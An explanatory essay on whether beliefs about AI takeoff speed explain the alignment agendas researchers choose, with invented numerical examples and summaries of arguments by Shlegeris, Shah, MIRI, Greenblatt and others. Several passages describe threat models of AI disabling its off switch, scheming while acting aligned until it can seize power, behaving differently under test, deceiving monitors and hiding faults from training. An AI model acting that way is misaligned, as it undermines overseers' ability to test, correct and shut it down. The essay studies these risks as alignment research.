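# Do beliefs about AI takeoff speed explain which alignment agendas researchers choose?

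## Takeoff speed, research agendas and what counts as an explanation

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers intend. They disagree about method, with some proving theorems about idealised agents and others running experiments on existing language models. They also disagree about AI takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, which some expect to take days and others years. According to a common account of the field, researchers who expect a fast takeoff choose theory and those who expect a slow one choose experiments.

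Beliefs about takeoff speed may well explain which agendas researchers choose, but a researcher's training, employer, funding or opinion of how hard alignment is could produce the same pattern of choices. Telling these explanations apart first requires a definition of "takeoff speed", because people use the phrase for several different things.

### What takeoff speed means

In its plainest sense, takeoff speed is how long a takeoff lasts in calendar time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs this way in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In Daniel Kokotajlo's summary for the research group AI Impacts, a fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. In the debate over research agendas, a fast takeoff now means one that takes days to months, with little warning from weaker systems. A slow or gradual takeoff, which Bostrom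 would have called moderate, takes years, and powerful but weaker systems are already in wide use during it.

The length of a takeoff also depends on which events mark its start and end. In a post for the blog Planned Obsolescence, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra notes that the classic definition runs from artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI about as capable as people across the board) to superintelligence, and that both are hard to pin down. She prefers to track physical technology. If AI could do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics in 2028, her measure would be how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields then made in each calendar year. On the fast view, AI that improves AI becomes unfathomably superhuman within months, while physical technology barely changes, and then produces centuries' worth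 of inventions in months or less. On the slow view, the same feedback loop has to wait until machines also automate the physical side of AI production, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years.

A second meaning is smoothness, or whether capability climbs in many small steps or a few big ones. Smooth progress can still have abrupt effects. Scott Alexander (2022), in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, imagines an AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. The year it goes from 5 to 15 leads to a minor paper about a benchmark, while the year it goes from 66 to 200 changes society completely, even though the growth rate is the same in both.

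The third meaning concerns the economy before AI reaches its full power. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and the best-known defender of the gradual view, proposed in 2018 to call a takeoff slow if world output completes a doubling within four years before it first doubles within one year. Output now grows just under 3% a year, which doubles it about every 25 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. One advantage of this definition is that it can be checked against history. Kokotajlo looked for times when output doubled in some number of years without ever having doubled before in four times as many years, and found only two apparent cases, both before 3000 BC.

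However, economic output can fail to reflect changes in AI capability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the alignment field and Christiano's chief opponent on this question, made this point in a debate with Christiano that Alexander recounts. Regulators may keep useful AI off the market for years, and a deceptive AI may hide what it can do until it no longer needs to. In either case, capability could rise steadily while the growth figures stayed flat.

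Timelines are beliefs about when human-level AI arrives, while takeoff speed is how fast things move afterwards. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, treating the two as separate axes of a grid. The word "slow" makes them easy to confuse, as Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, complains in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* (2024). For a long time he thought "slow takeoff" meant one that takes more calendar time, when people who used the term mostly meant a smooth one. He weakly expects a smooth takeoff to finish sooner, because useful early AI would help to build later AI.

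One also can't infer a person's takeoff view from their timelines. *Short timelines* presents a case that a slow takeoff is more likely if AGI comes soon, partly because only a handful of companies would have to coordinate. Cotra, by contrast, thinks people who expect a slower takeoff probably also expect full automation of science to come later.

The duration of takeoff and the amount of warning matter most for the choice of agenda. Experimenters need systems similar enough to the dangerous ones to learn from, and enough time to use what they learn. Neither requires a boom in world output. A researcher can therefore consistently forecast a fast takeoff by Christiano's economic measure and still expect several years of informative experiments. Choosing experimental work would not make that researcher a counterexample to the claim that takeoff beliefs explain agendas.

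### Theoretical and empirical agendas

An agenda is a sustained line of research with its own problem and methods, and an account of how the results would help. Theoretical agendas, such as agent foundations (the study of idealised agents), use mathematics and conceptual analysis.

The off switch is a typical problem in agent foundations, and theorists work on it without studying any existing AI system. Suppose an agent always picks the action with the highest expected utility, where utility is a number that scores outcomes by the agent's own goals, and its developers fit it with an off switch. If the agent expects 10 units of utility from running on and 4 from a shutdown, it gains by disabling the switch. If the developers raise the value of a shutdown to 12, it gains by pressing the switch itself. Theorists try to prove either that some general rule for setting the utilities would leave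 the agent with no reason to disable or press the switch, even when it could build a successor without one, or that no such rule can exist.

Empirical agendas, also called prosaic alignment, involve experiments on existing machine-learning systems. In adversarial training, for example, researchers search for prompts that make a language model misbehave, train the model to behave well on those prompts, and then search again to measure which attacks still succeed. *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* (2022), by the alignment researcher Buck Shlegeris, counts adversarial training among the prosaic ideas, together with debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a judge evaluate their answers.

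Takeoff speed supposedly affects which agendas researchers choose because it affects how much they can learn by trial and error. Alexander writes that if takeoff is fast, people must have alignment theory ready beforehand, "prepared blindly without any experimental trial-and-error". If it is slow, they can test AIs slightly below human level and see how they respond. An online textbook by CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, gives a small-scale example using jailbreaks, the tricks by which users get a model to ignore its rules. When developers learn of a jailbreak today, they patch it in the next version. They could keep doing this in a slow takeoff, but in a fast one they might have to fix every jailbreak before release, because the system could become too powerful to modify safely before a patch was ready.

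That reasoning needs further steps before it favors either theory or experiment. Alexander instead concludes from it that the slower the takeoff people expect, the more they should work on steering governments and companies. Shlegeris argues that takeoff speed changes the whole job of a safety researcher.

### Justifying an agenda and causing its choice

The claim that beliefs about takeoff speed "explain" research agendas can mean two things. It can mean that the belief, if true, is a good reason to do the work, which anyone can judge from the argument alone. It can also mean that the belief led particular researchers to choose their agendas, which can only be judged with evidence about those researchers.

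What causes a researcher to choose an agenda can differ from what justifies it. A number theorist might enter alignment through the off-switch problem because it is the only part of the field she is equipped for, then read Alexander's passage and cite it in every later grant application. If the argument is sound, her belief justifies her agenda, even though it didn't lead her to choose it. An engineer might drop his experiments the week he becomes convinced of a fast takeoff. His belief would then have caused the change, but it would be a poor justification if the experiments were useful at any takeoff speed.

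We can use a counterfactual test to judge whether a takeoff belief caused a researcher's choice of agenda: would they have chosen differently had they believed otherwise? We start with the same talents, training and job offers, change only the takeoff belief, and follow the consequences of that change. The number theorist would still choose the same agenda, but the engineer would not. The test has a known weakness when someone has two reasons and either would have been enough alone. If a takeoff belief and a job offer were each enough, removing either one would leave the choice unchanged. Neither would then pass the test, though it would be odd to say that the choice had no cause.

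Nobody can directly test whether a researcher would have chosen a different agenda if they had held a different belief about takeoff speed. The agenda itself isn't reliable evidence of that belief, because people may not work on the scenario they think likely. The Global Priorities Project, a research group in the effective altruism movement, argued that much more safety work will get done anyway in a slow takeoff, which leaves more time for it, so an extra piece of work today is likely to make a larger difference in a fast one. The group therefore recommended that safety research focus on fast takeoff as a hedge, while favouring efforts to make a slow takeoff more likely.

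An example with invented numbers shows how this affects the inference. Suppose a researcher's leverage, the difference that one more researcher makes in a given scenario, is 5 units if they prepare for a fast takeoff and get one, and 1 unit if they prepare for a slow takeoff and get one. A researcher who puts the chance of a fast takeoff at 20% expects 0.2 × 5 = 1.0 from preparing for it and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 from preparing for a slow one. She therefore prepares for a fast takeoff, even though she considers it only a quarter as likely. If she put the chance at 10%, the figures would be 0.5 and 0.9, and she would prepare for a slow takeoff instead.

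So her takeoff belief did cause her choice, even though her agenda and her forecast seem to clash. Her choice changes when the probability she gives a fast takeoff crosses one in six. A questionnaire that asked only which kind of takeoff she expected would record "slow" both just above and just below that threshold, and so miss the effect. Real people also hold this belief by degrees. According to Alexander, Christiano himself gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

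### Three ways to misread a correlation

Suppose a survey finds that researchers who expect a fast takeoff do more theory. Their belief may have directly influenced that choice, but there are three other standard explanations.

A confounder influences both the belief and the agenda, so the two can be correlated even if neither causes the other. Mathematical training might be one, if it inclines people towards proofs and also brings them into circles where most colleagues expect a fast takeoff. A mediator is an intermediate step through which the belief affects the agenda. For example, expecting a fast takeoff might make alignment look harder, and that difficulty might then push someone towards theory. In reverse causation, the work shapes the belief. An engineer who has spent three years watching models get slightly better with each training run may well come to expect further gradual improvement.

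This invented example shows how strong a correlation between takeoff beliefs and choice of agenda a confounder alone can produce. A field has 50 mathematicians and 50 machine-learning engineers. Forty of the mathematicians and ten of the engineers expect a fast takeoff. 80% of the mathematicians and 10% of the engineers do theory, whichever takeoff they expect.

| Invented example | Expect fast takeoff | Of whom do theory | Expect slow takeoff | Of whom do theory |
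|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 mathematicians | 40 | 32 (80%) | 10 | 8 (80%) |
| 50 engineers | 10 | 1 (10%) | 40 | 4 (10%) |
| All 100 | 50 | 33 (66%) | 50 | 12 (24%) |

Within each profession, fast and slow believers are equally likely to do theory. In the bottom row, which combines the professions, two thirds of the fast believers do theory but only a quarter of the slow believers do, a gap of 42 percentage points. A reader who saw only that row would think it confirmed the common account.

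Fast believers do theory more often than slow believers only because more of them are mathematicians. Mathematicians make up 80% of the fast believers and 20% of the slow ones, a difference of 60 percentage points, and they are 70 points more likely than engineers to do theory. Multiplying the two differences (0.6 × 0.7) gives 0.42, exactly the gap in the bottom row. There would be no gap if mathematicians and engineers held the same mix of takeoff views or did theory at the same rate.

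Comparing people within professions is right here if we assume that they chose their professions before they formed a view of takeoff, and for unrelated reasons. But suppose many of the mathematicians had read about fast takeoff as teenagers and studied mathematics in order to work on alignment theory. Profession would then be a mediator. The belief would have caused many of the agenda choices, and comparing mathematicians only with mathematicians would hide that effect. The numbers in the table could be the same in both cases, so to tell them apart we would need to know whether the belief or the profession came first, and why each person studied what they did.

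In practice, these comparisons also depend on small groups of people. In the example, the comparison among mathematicians rests on the 10 who expect a slow takeoff, and the comparison among engineers rests on the 10 who expect a fast one. If one of those 10 mathematicians moved from theory to experiments, the share of the group working on theory would fall from 80% to 70%.

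## The case that takeoff beliefs guide the choice of agenda

Several alignment researchers have explained how beliefs about takeoff speed should change what a person works on. They disagree about which agenda each belief favours, and one of their arguments is that people who expect a slow takeoff still have a reason to prepare for a fast one.

### Work that industry will do anyway

Buck Shlegeris begins *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* by asking who will do the alignment research. In a slow takeoff, companies run into alignment problems before anyone builds AGI, in products too weak to threaten anyone's survival. A company whose model gives customers confident wrong answers loses money, so it pays engineers to fix the problem. In time these engineers far outnumber the people who entered the field because they feared an AI takeover.

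A researcher who expects this should forecast which problems industry will solve unprompted and work on the others. Shlegeris fears that the companies' own researchers will be too incautious or won't plan far enough ahead, so the researcher has to find where those failings will matter. The choice of project then depends partly on predicting which problems will be obvious, to whom, and when.

In a fast takeoff, the danger never looks much more obvious than it did in 2022, so few outsiders start working on it, and the people who already worry about AI takeover have to do most of the work. They can choose projects as scientists normally do, by picking a technical problem that needs solving and trying to solve it.

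The discussion under the post illustrates the difference with two possible projects. The first is to train models well from fewer human judgements, which companies will want anyway because human judgements cost money. The second is to help people oversee AI on tasks they find hard to judge. This matters for preventing a takeover, but the wider research community will probably put it off, so someone who expects a slow takeoff should prefer the second project. Both projects are experimental, so Shlegeris's argument is a clearer guide to which experiments to run than to whether to run experiments at all. It could even support theory in a slow takeoff, since a company with a product to ship has little reason to pay for proofs about idealised agents.

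Shlegeris applies the same reasoning to some well-known alignment schemes. He expects developers to use simple versions of adversarial training, debate, and iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) by default. IDA is Paul Christiano's scheme in which people use an AI's help to train a better AI, then repeat the process. Shlegeris now thinks the people who proposed these schemes were working out the limits of what developers would do anyway. He sums this up as "IDA is futurism, not a proposal", which he admits is slightly exaggerated.

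The argument depends on industry's fixes being useful for aligning more dangerous systems. One commenter imagines developers who make a self-driving car behave with 1,001 patches, such as a small preference for looking at street signs, none of which would help align a different kind of system. Another commenter imagines a company whose language model steers its answers towards romance and picks up a new quirk whenever it is retrained. The company throws away a fifth of the model's output, so it has a reason to look for a deeper fix. If companies mostly write patches, or train their models to hide faults, as the alignment researcher John Wentworth expects, a slow takeoff would leave safety researchers with nearly as much to do as a fast one.

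Shlegeris also describes how his own thinking changed, which is some evidence about causes as well as reasons. He had been mostly persuaded of slow takeoff for some time before he noticed that he still pictured alignment research as if takeoff would be fast, which had made it hard for him to communicate with people who held the slow view. A survey during that period would have recorded him as expecting a slow takeoff, although that belief had not yet changed how he pictured the research. He doesn't name a project that he took up or dropped once it did.

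### Gradual progress as a reason for optimism

Takeoff beliefs can also affect priorities by changing how much danger a researcher sees. One example is AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019). Shah, an alignment researcher who was then a PhD student at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated a roughly 90% chance that AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even if people concerned with the long-term future took no further action. He called the estimate extremely rough.

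Shah's biggest reason was gradual development. He argued that if AI improves gradually, systems will fail in ways short of extinction before any can fail catastrophically. He thought that an AI able to cause extinction would almost certainly have to deceive people, and he would be very surprised if no weaker system had tried deception first. He expected AI researchers to then investigate and fix the cause. He knew that others expected researchers to hide the symptom and redeploy the system, but he pointed to the large amount of research on fairness that followed the discovery of biased AI systems.

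He put the total risk of doom at 10%, but at 70% or more if the best AI went from below human level to far above it within a week. He trusted the second figure even less than his others. Together, the figures imply that he thought such a jump was at most about 14% likely (0.10 ÷ 0.70). Any risk without a jump would lower that limit.

It is less clear how this belief affected his research. Rohin Shah later summarised four of AI Impacts' interviews with optimistic researchers, including his own. The interviewees thought large jumps relatively unlikely, and were more hopeful about solving alignment later, when there is more evidence about powerful systems. That could be a reason to run experiments on each new generation of models, but also to put off alignment research or leave it to others.

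In the 2019 interview, Shah gave a different reason for his own choice of work. He was mostly trying to get AI researchers to think about how systems work with people after deployment, because for a while he hadn't seen any research that felt useful for solving alignment itself. He had since found some, and said he would probably switch to it after finishing his thesis. The interviewers didn't ask whether a different view of takeoff would change his research. They did ask whether it would change if he learned that evolution had built a lot of knowledge into human brains, which would lengthen his timelines, and he said he would need more than two minutes to think about it.

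AI Impacts also recorded Shah's disagreements with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the group most closely associated with agent foundations. He thought MIRI expected a fast takeoff, which he did not expect himself. But he also thought that proving an AI system to be aligned or beneficial was basically impossible. That opinion would have kept him away from much theoretical work, whatever he believed about takeoff.

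### Google DeepMind's assumption of continuity

Six years later, Shah was the first author of *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a long account of Google DeepMind's safety research. The programme it describes is largely empirical. It would use AI systems to help people judge the output of other AI systems, train models on those judgements, and monitor and restrict the models in case the training fails. One of its five assumptions is "approximate continuity", which means that general AI capabilities will not jump far as long as inputs such as computing power, data and research effort grow gradually.

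Continuity makes the experiments informative. If next year's model is only moderately more capable than this year's, developers can test a safety method now, see where it starts to fail, and fix it before the stakes rise much. They can also strengthen the sandboxes in which models run before any model can copy itself out. Their methods need to work only on systems that could plausibly arise over the next several steps of scaling, not on an arbitrarily powerful AI. Shah and colleagues accept that this reasoning would fail if a single step led from current chatbots to an AI that made all human work obsolete. In that case, they think developers would very likely have missed some major problem.

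They can tolerate jumps that are small, rare and confined to narrow skills. As evidence that larger jumps are unusual, they cite work that predicted scores on broad benchmarks to within 20 percentage points across a tenfold increase in computing power. Performance on individual tasks is less predictable, but they found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90% accuracy in one step, and the two they describe involved roughly ten times as much computing power or more. This is decent evidence about past progress, but it can't rule out a future method that scales differently. They say a new paradigm would force them to rethink the approach.

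However, approximate continuity puts no limit on how fast AI improves in calendar time. If superintelligence is ten rounds of research beyond AGI and each round takes people six months, the takeoff lasts five years. If AIs do the research and finish each round in a week, it lasts ten weeks. Safety researchers get the same ten intermediate systems to study in both cases, but in the second they have only a week for each. Shah and colleagues answer that AI will have to speed up safety research as well. So they could expect a takeoff of a few months and still choose experiments without contradicting themselves.

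The choice of agenda may depend on how long people have useful AI helpers before superintelligence arrives. Ajeya Cotra said on Rob Wiblin's podcast in October 2025 that the period between AI automating AI research and uncontrollably powerful AI might be a year or less. She is fairly optimistic about using early AI systems to align their successors, but no company has committed a definite share of its AI labour to this. She advises spending the time before that period begins on work that inherently takes long to complete. Some researchers might take this as a reason to start on theory now, since AI helpers may not have time to finish it later. Others might run experiments on how to get trustworthy research from AI systems they don't trust.

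Shah and colleagues say they left foundational research out of Google DeepMind's plan because of timelines, so their belief in continuity doesn't explain the omission either. They find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, and a developer needs safety measures it can put in place quickly, while foundational research could take many years to produce results. They still recommend investing in agent foundations as a longer-term bet. A researcher who shared their belief in continuity but expected AGI in 2060 could reasonably work on theory. The plan is also a company document with 30 authors, and its reasons for the programme as a whole need not be any one author's reasons for joining it.

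### Preparing for a takeoff that probably won't happen

Writing for the Global Priorities Project, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord argue for preparing for a fast takeoff because a slow one would allow much more safety work. They expect public concern to spread during a slow takeoff until society does perhaps hundreds of times as much safety work as before. Researchers would also know by then what kind of AI they were dealing with, which could make their work several times more valuable.

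Some research has to happen in sequence, so extra people can't always make up for a late start. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes makes this point against Shlegeris. Cotton-Barratt and Ord acknowledge the benefit of sequential work, but they expect the quantity of later work to outweigh it. They also thought, without offering data, that the AI safety community had already taken their argument into account and was sensibly concentrating on fast takeoff. If they were right, many researchers at the time chose their work because of arguments about takeoff, but didn't necessarily expect a fast one.

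They make an exception for decisions that could change the speed of takeoff. Their example is neuromorphic AI, which imitates the structure of the brain. People who assume a fast takeoff have argued against building such a system because it would be hard to understand and control. But a system that is hard to understand may also be bad at improving itself, which would make a fast takeoff less likely. Anyone who simply assumed a fast takeoff would miss this advantage.

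To compare agendas in this way, a researcher needs to estimate how much difference one more person makes. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano supposes that really solving the problem might cut the risk from 10% to 5%, and that one additional person could easily contribute a thousandth of that reduction. That person would lower the risk by 1 in 20,000, which he considers worthwhile.

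Christiano's sum doesn't separate fast from slow takeoff. If *p* is the probability of a fast takeoff, the expected value of joining an agenda is:

*p* × (marginal effect in a fast takeoff) + (1 − *p*) × (marginal effect in a slow takeoff)

Real agendas are usually worth something in both scenarios. In the invented example below, one more theorist is worth 10 units in a fast takeoff and 1 in a slow one, while one more experimenter is worth 1 unit in a fast takeoff and 2 in a slow one. The last three columns show the expected value of each for people who assign different probabilities to a fast takeoff.

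| Invented example | Worth if fast | Worth if slow | *p* = 5% | *p* = 15% | *p* = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 10 | 1 | 1.45 | 2.35 | 8.20 |
| Experiments | 1 | 2 | 1.95 | 1.85 | 1.20 |

Theory is worth 9 units more than experiments in a fast takeoff and 1 unit less in a slow one. If *p* is the probability of a fast takeoff, theory is the better choice when 9*p* > 1 − *p*, which is when *p* is above 10%.

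The person who puts fast takeoff at 15% and the person who puts it at 80% should both do theory, despite their strong disagreement. Only the person at 5% should run experiments. If everyone in the field reasoned this way and nobody put fast takeoff below 10%, they would all do theory. A survey would then find no correlation between takeoff beliefs and agendas, even though each researcher had used a takeoff belief to choose an agenda. Shah's 2019 figures allow the chance of a sudden jump to be anywhere up to 14%, so they don't show whether this reasoning would lead him to theory or experiments.

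### If alignment is hopeless in a fast takeoff

The conclusion of that example depends mostly on the 10 units assigned to theory in a fast takeoff, and many researchers would dispute that number. A researcher with few colleagues contributes a larger share of the total work, but that doesn't help if the total falls far short of what the problem requires. A theorist might also need experiments to find out which theory is right, and a fast takeoff leaves no time for them.

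If we change only the 10, so that theory is worth *a* units in a fast takeoff, theory is the better choice when *p* is greater than 1/*a*. At *a* = 2, the threshold is 50%, so the person at 15% should now run experiments and the person at 80% should do theory, as in the common account of the field. If *a* is 1 or less, nobody should do theory, however confident they are of a fast takeoff.

A reader put a version of this objection to Cotton-Barratt and Ord, using a curve of the chance of success against the amount of safety work. If the curve is S-shaped, the first efforts achieve almost nothing, later ones achieve a lot, and the last ones add little. If takeoff is fast, the field might never get past the flat part at the start. A reply under the post accepts that this calls for some adjustment, but only a modest one, because no argument so far about the difficulty of alignment is very robust.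 It also points out that the answer depends on the scale of the horizontal axis. On a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the amount of work by the same factor, an S-shaped curve can mean that the earliest work helps most.

Some invented numbers show why. Suppose researchers complete 100 researcher-years of work before a fast takeoff and 1,000 before a slow one. Suppose also that optimists and pessimists about early work agree that 1,000 researcher-years would give an even chance of success, and differ only in how they think that chance depends on the total, *W*. For the pessimist, the chance is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(*W* − 1,000)/150)), which is S-shaped on an ordinary scale. For the optimist, it is *W* ÷ (*W* + 1,000), which is S-shaped only on a logarithmic scale.

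| Invented example | Chance of success if fast | Gain from one more year of work | Chance of success if slow | Gain from one more year of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist about early work | 0.2% | 0.0016 points | 50% | 0.167 points |
| Optimist about early work | 9% | 0.083 points | 50% | 0.025 points |

For the pessimist, an extra year of work does about 100 times as much good in a slow takeoff as in a fast one, whereas for the optimist it does about three times as much good in a fast takeoff, although success there is still unlikely. If each can prepare for only one scenario, the pessimist should prepare for a fast takeoff only if it is more than 99% likely, and the optimist should do so if it is more than 23% likely. If both put the chance at 50%, they should still do different work, because they disagree about how hard alignment is to solve with little time.

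## The case that beliefs about alignment difficulty matter more

Researchers who agree about takeoff speed can still choose different agendas because they disagree about how hard alignment is. According to the main rival explanation, this disagreement determines most choices of agenda. People who think alignment is easier trust experiments on current models, while people who think it is very hard distrust them, however slow they expect takeoff to be.

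Some of the best evidence for this explanation comes from a 2025 debate in the comments under *The Problem*, MIRI's introduction to AI as an extinction threat. *The Problem* argues that human-level AI will probably lead quickly to superintelligence and that governments should halt progress towards it. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% if governments don't act aggressively and soon. Buck Shlegeris objected that this case relies on a fast takeoff. Yudkowsky and others on MIRI's side replied that the central problem would remain even if takeoff were slow.

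### The first critical try

The "first critical try", a phrase Yudkowsky used in *AGI Ruin* (2022), is the first time safety methods must work on a system that could take over if they fail. MIRI argues that many of the problems with superintelligence don't appear in systems too weak to be dangerous, so developers will have to solve them on the first critical try, with little time and no practice. Shlegeris cited this argument as one that holds only in a fast takeoff. If roughly human-level AI exists for several years first, developers get time and practice.

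Yudkowsky disagreed, and told a story about someone raising a dragon in a city. A baby dragon is too weak to do much harm, so its owner can recover from mistakes, but an adult can burn the city down. Whether the dragon matures in a day or a decade, the owner can rely only on what they learned from raising the baby when they first face the adult. The city has the same problem if a hundred owners raise a hundred dragons that mature at slightly different rates.

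Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, thinks slow progress would help people learn to align AI but would not give them a second attempt. In *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), his reply to a review of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he compares the problem to deflecting an asteroid. Engineers with only one chance could draw on everything they knew about spaceflight, but everyone would still die if they missed.

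Many of MIRI's critics, including Paul Christiano, agree that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try. Christiano rejects the further claim that developers can't learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Only that further claim counts against empirical work. Experiments on weak systems are good preparation for the critical try if their lessons carry over well. Otherwise, developers need something else, such as a theory.

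Lessons from earlier AI models can fail to carry over to later ones even when capability rises smoothly. A commenter on the LessWrong post *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* explains how. Suppose several generations of AI have been scheming, which means pretending to share their developers' aims while waiting for a chance to take power. None has tried, because none could have succeeded. The developers see good behaviour in every test and conclude that their training works. Then they run a slightly more capable model that could succeed, and it tries to take power.

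A participant in the MIRI discussion compares this to a satellite that runs different code in "test mode" and "launch mode", and which engineers may test only in test mode. Developers could try staging a fake takeover opportunity to see what the AI does, but the participant doubts that they could fool a superintelligence. Shlegeris replies that developers could also run such tests on weaker AIs and use them to improve their methods.

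Shlegeris's main objection is that Yudkowsky treats two thresholds as one. AIs may become inclined to plot against people at one level of capability and able to defeat them at another. If the inclination comes much earlier, developers can study plotting in AIs that are too weak to succeed and bad at hiding it. If the ability comes much earlier, developers can use AIs that aren't plotting, and are better at research than they are, to help align the next generation. The dragon story is most worrying if both arrive together, and Shlegeris sees no strong reason to expect that.

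Even this reply depends partly on takeoff speed, as Shlegeris acknowledges. Suppose the two thresholds are four generations of models apart. Developers have two years between the thresholds if each generation takes six months, but only four weeks if each takes a week.

Yudkowsky then assumed gradual progress for the sake of argument and still predicted failure. In his example, 24 things change between AIs whose failures people can survive and AIs whose failures they can't. Researchers notice early signs of 12 of these changes, find another 6 by deliberately looking for them, and are surprised by the last 6. The surprises cause a third of their solutions to fail, and everyone dies.

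That ending assumes that every solution has to work. One commenter suggested building several monitors instead, any of which could raise the alarm alone. If five safeguards each have a two-thirds chance of surviving the surprises, independently of the others, there is a 13% chance that all five work and a 99.6% chance that at least one does. But an AI that can deceive one monitor may be able to deceive them all, and if the safeguards always fail together, the chance that at least one works falls to 67%.

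Shlegeris also doubted that two dozen things would change at once, because machine learning doesn't usually produce so many large jumps. He said he would expect more surprises if every tenfold increase in effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) brought strange new behaviour that researchers couldn't have found in weaker models even by looking, but he didn't think they had seen many cases like that. Yudkowsky answered that only what researchers did find matters, not what they could have found.

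By then they were discussing different questions. Shlegeris was asking what careful researchers could learn in a gradual takeoff, and said real AI companies would probably be wildly more reckless. Yudkowsky was predicting what would happen in practice. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, tries to explain MIRI's views to the rest of the field in *MIRI’s communications strategy, with the public and with us*. He says it took him a surprisingly long time to see how much those views depend on human and institutional weakness. Two people could therefore agree about the technical problem and still give very different answers when asked how hard alignment is.

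### Whether a few years would change the plan

One contributor to *The Problem* told Shlegeris that, so far, they didn't expect the distinction between fast and slow takeoff to affect what people should do. They were 70% confident that most of the essay's points also hold in a slow takeoff, and later added that they were "not committed to fast takeoff". They worried that people had already lost many of the technical means of changing course, and that more capable AI wouldn't restore them, however quickly or slowly it arrived. They favoured a moratorium on development because they were deeply uncertain and thought it would solve the most problems in the most scenarios.

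This is roughly what someone would say if difficulty rather than takeoff speed had determined their plan. But the contributor called themselves the biggest outlier at MIRI, and the essay they were defending includes a forecast of a quick transition to superintelligence.

Shlegeris estimated that a slow takeoff, with three years of near-human AI, would make an AI takeover look about three times less likely. He put the overall chance of takeover at about 35%. He expected such a period to help because human-level AI would make the danger more obvious, and because researchers could put the AIs to work on alignment and study when and why they become misaligned. Developers could also give these AIs sensitive tasks that they wouldn't trust a superintelligence with.

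The MIRI contributor found these hopes too speculative to plan around. Each had some chance of working, but the contributor expected them to fail together, so having many added little. They also thought people who planned to use the window were too confident about what it would look like.

Herd reads MIRI's risk model the same way. People build AI that pursues goals, the goals don't match human ones closely enough, and the AI eventually outsmarts everyone, whether that takes a day or a hundred years. He concludes that if alignment is very hard, people have to stop developing AI, and if it is less hard, they should mainly work on alignment. A commenter on his post replies that the level of risk alone doesn't determine which approach to favor. Someone can think the risk is high and still expect government involvement to make it worse, or think it is moderate and want governments to end the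 race between companies.

However, Herd's plan depends on takeoff speed. He wants developers to build AI whose central goal is to follow instructions, then use each version's help to align the next. He says this wouldn't work at all in a very fast takeoff. So while his belief about difficulty makes technical work seem worthwhile to him, this particular project seems feasible because of what he believes about takeoff.

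### Greenblatt's handover calculation

The philosopher Will MacAskill, whose review of the book appears in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, describes a chain in which people align an AI just short of human level, then work with that AI to align the next one, and so on. Ryan Greenblatt, who works with Shlegeris at the safety group Redwood Research, estimated how much research the AIs could do at one point in such a chain.

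Greenblatt starts with AIs that are almost perfectly aligned with the company that trained them. They are slightly better than top human experts at AI research, safety research and philosophy. The company puts 20% of its resources into aligning future models and 80% into making them more capable. He guesses, with very wide error bars, that these AIs would do 3 million years' worth of labour per calendar year, with each copy working at about 50 times human speed.

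Those figures imply 60,000 copies (3,000,000 ÷ 50), of which a fifth, or 12,000, work on alignment. Greenblatt rounds this to 10,000. At 50 times human speed, they do as much work in two months as 10,000 top experts would in about eight years. If the company waits six months, it gets 25 years of work. If the AIs then become five times as productive, another two months adds about 40 years.

Greenblatt expects later AIs to start scheming eventually if nobody has done enough further alignment work, but he thinks this much labour would probably keep developers ahead of the problem. He concludes that anyone who still expects disaster after such a handover must think either takeoff is very fast or alignment is very hard. He also acknowledges that alignment research might need more computing power than the company has.

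The same numbers show when each belief matters. If alignment would take 10,000 top experts *D* years, the AIs, working at 50 times human speed, would need *D*/50 calendar years.

| If alignment would take 10,000 experts | The AIs need |
|---|---|
| 5 years | about 5 weeks |
| 100 years | 2 years |
| 1,000 years | 20 years |

Someone who thinks the answer is 1,000 years will expect failure whether takeoff lasts three weeks or three years, while someone who thinks it is 100 years should expect failure in three weeks but success in three years. Takeoff speed therefore matters most to people who think alignment is moderately hard, and matters little to those who think it is extremely hard.

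The MIRI contributor objected that the calculation assumes most of what is in dispute. It starts with aligned AIs that can do conceptual research too hard for people to check. Such AIs might already pose the same dangers as a superintelligence, and methods that work on today's models might not work on them.

Greenblatt took this to mean that the real disagreement comes earlier, over whether developers can align AIs of roughly human level. He thought it about 60% likely that such AIs wouldn't scheme until somewhat after they surpassed top human experts. He gave about a 35% chance that this would hold and that people would also have time for a successful handover, though he thought some less favourable scenarios would turn out well too. He expected experiments and ordinary machine-learning methods to help with both scheming and the rest of the problem, so his belief about difficulty supports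 his case for empirical work as much as his belief about takeoff does.

### Training that hides problems

In 2022 John Wentworth argued that training can hide problems even in a slow takeoff. If developers train a model to write code that people rate highly, its ratings go up when it makes fewer mistakes, but also when it makes mistakes that the raters can't see. Each round of training removes the failures that people notice, including ones that could have warned them of something worse. A slow takeoff then gives developers more years to become confident for bad reasons. MIRI similarly worries that training that rejects AIs with dangerous patterns of thought may only teach them to conceal those patterns.

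If Wentworth is right, learning that takeoff will be slow isn't a good enough reason to switch from theory to experiments. A researcher would also have to believe that experiments can uncover problems that training hides.

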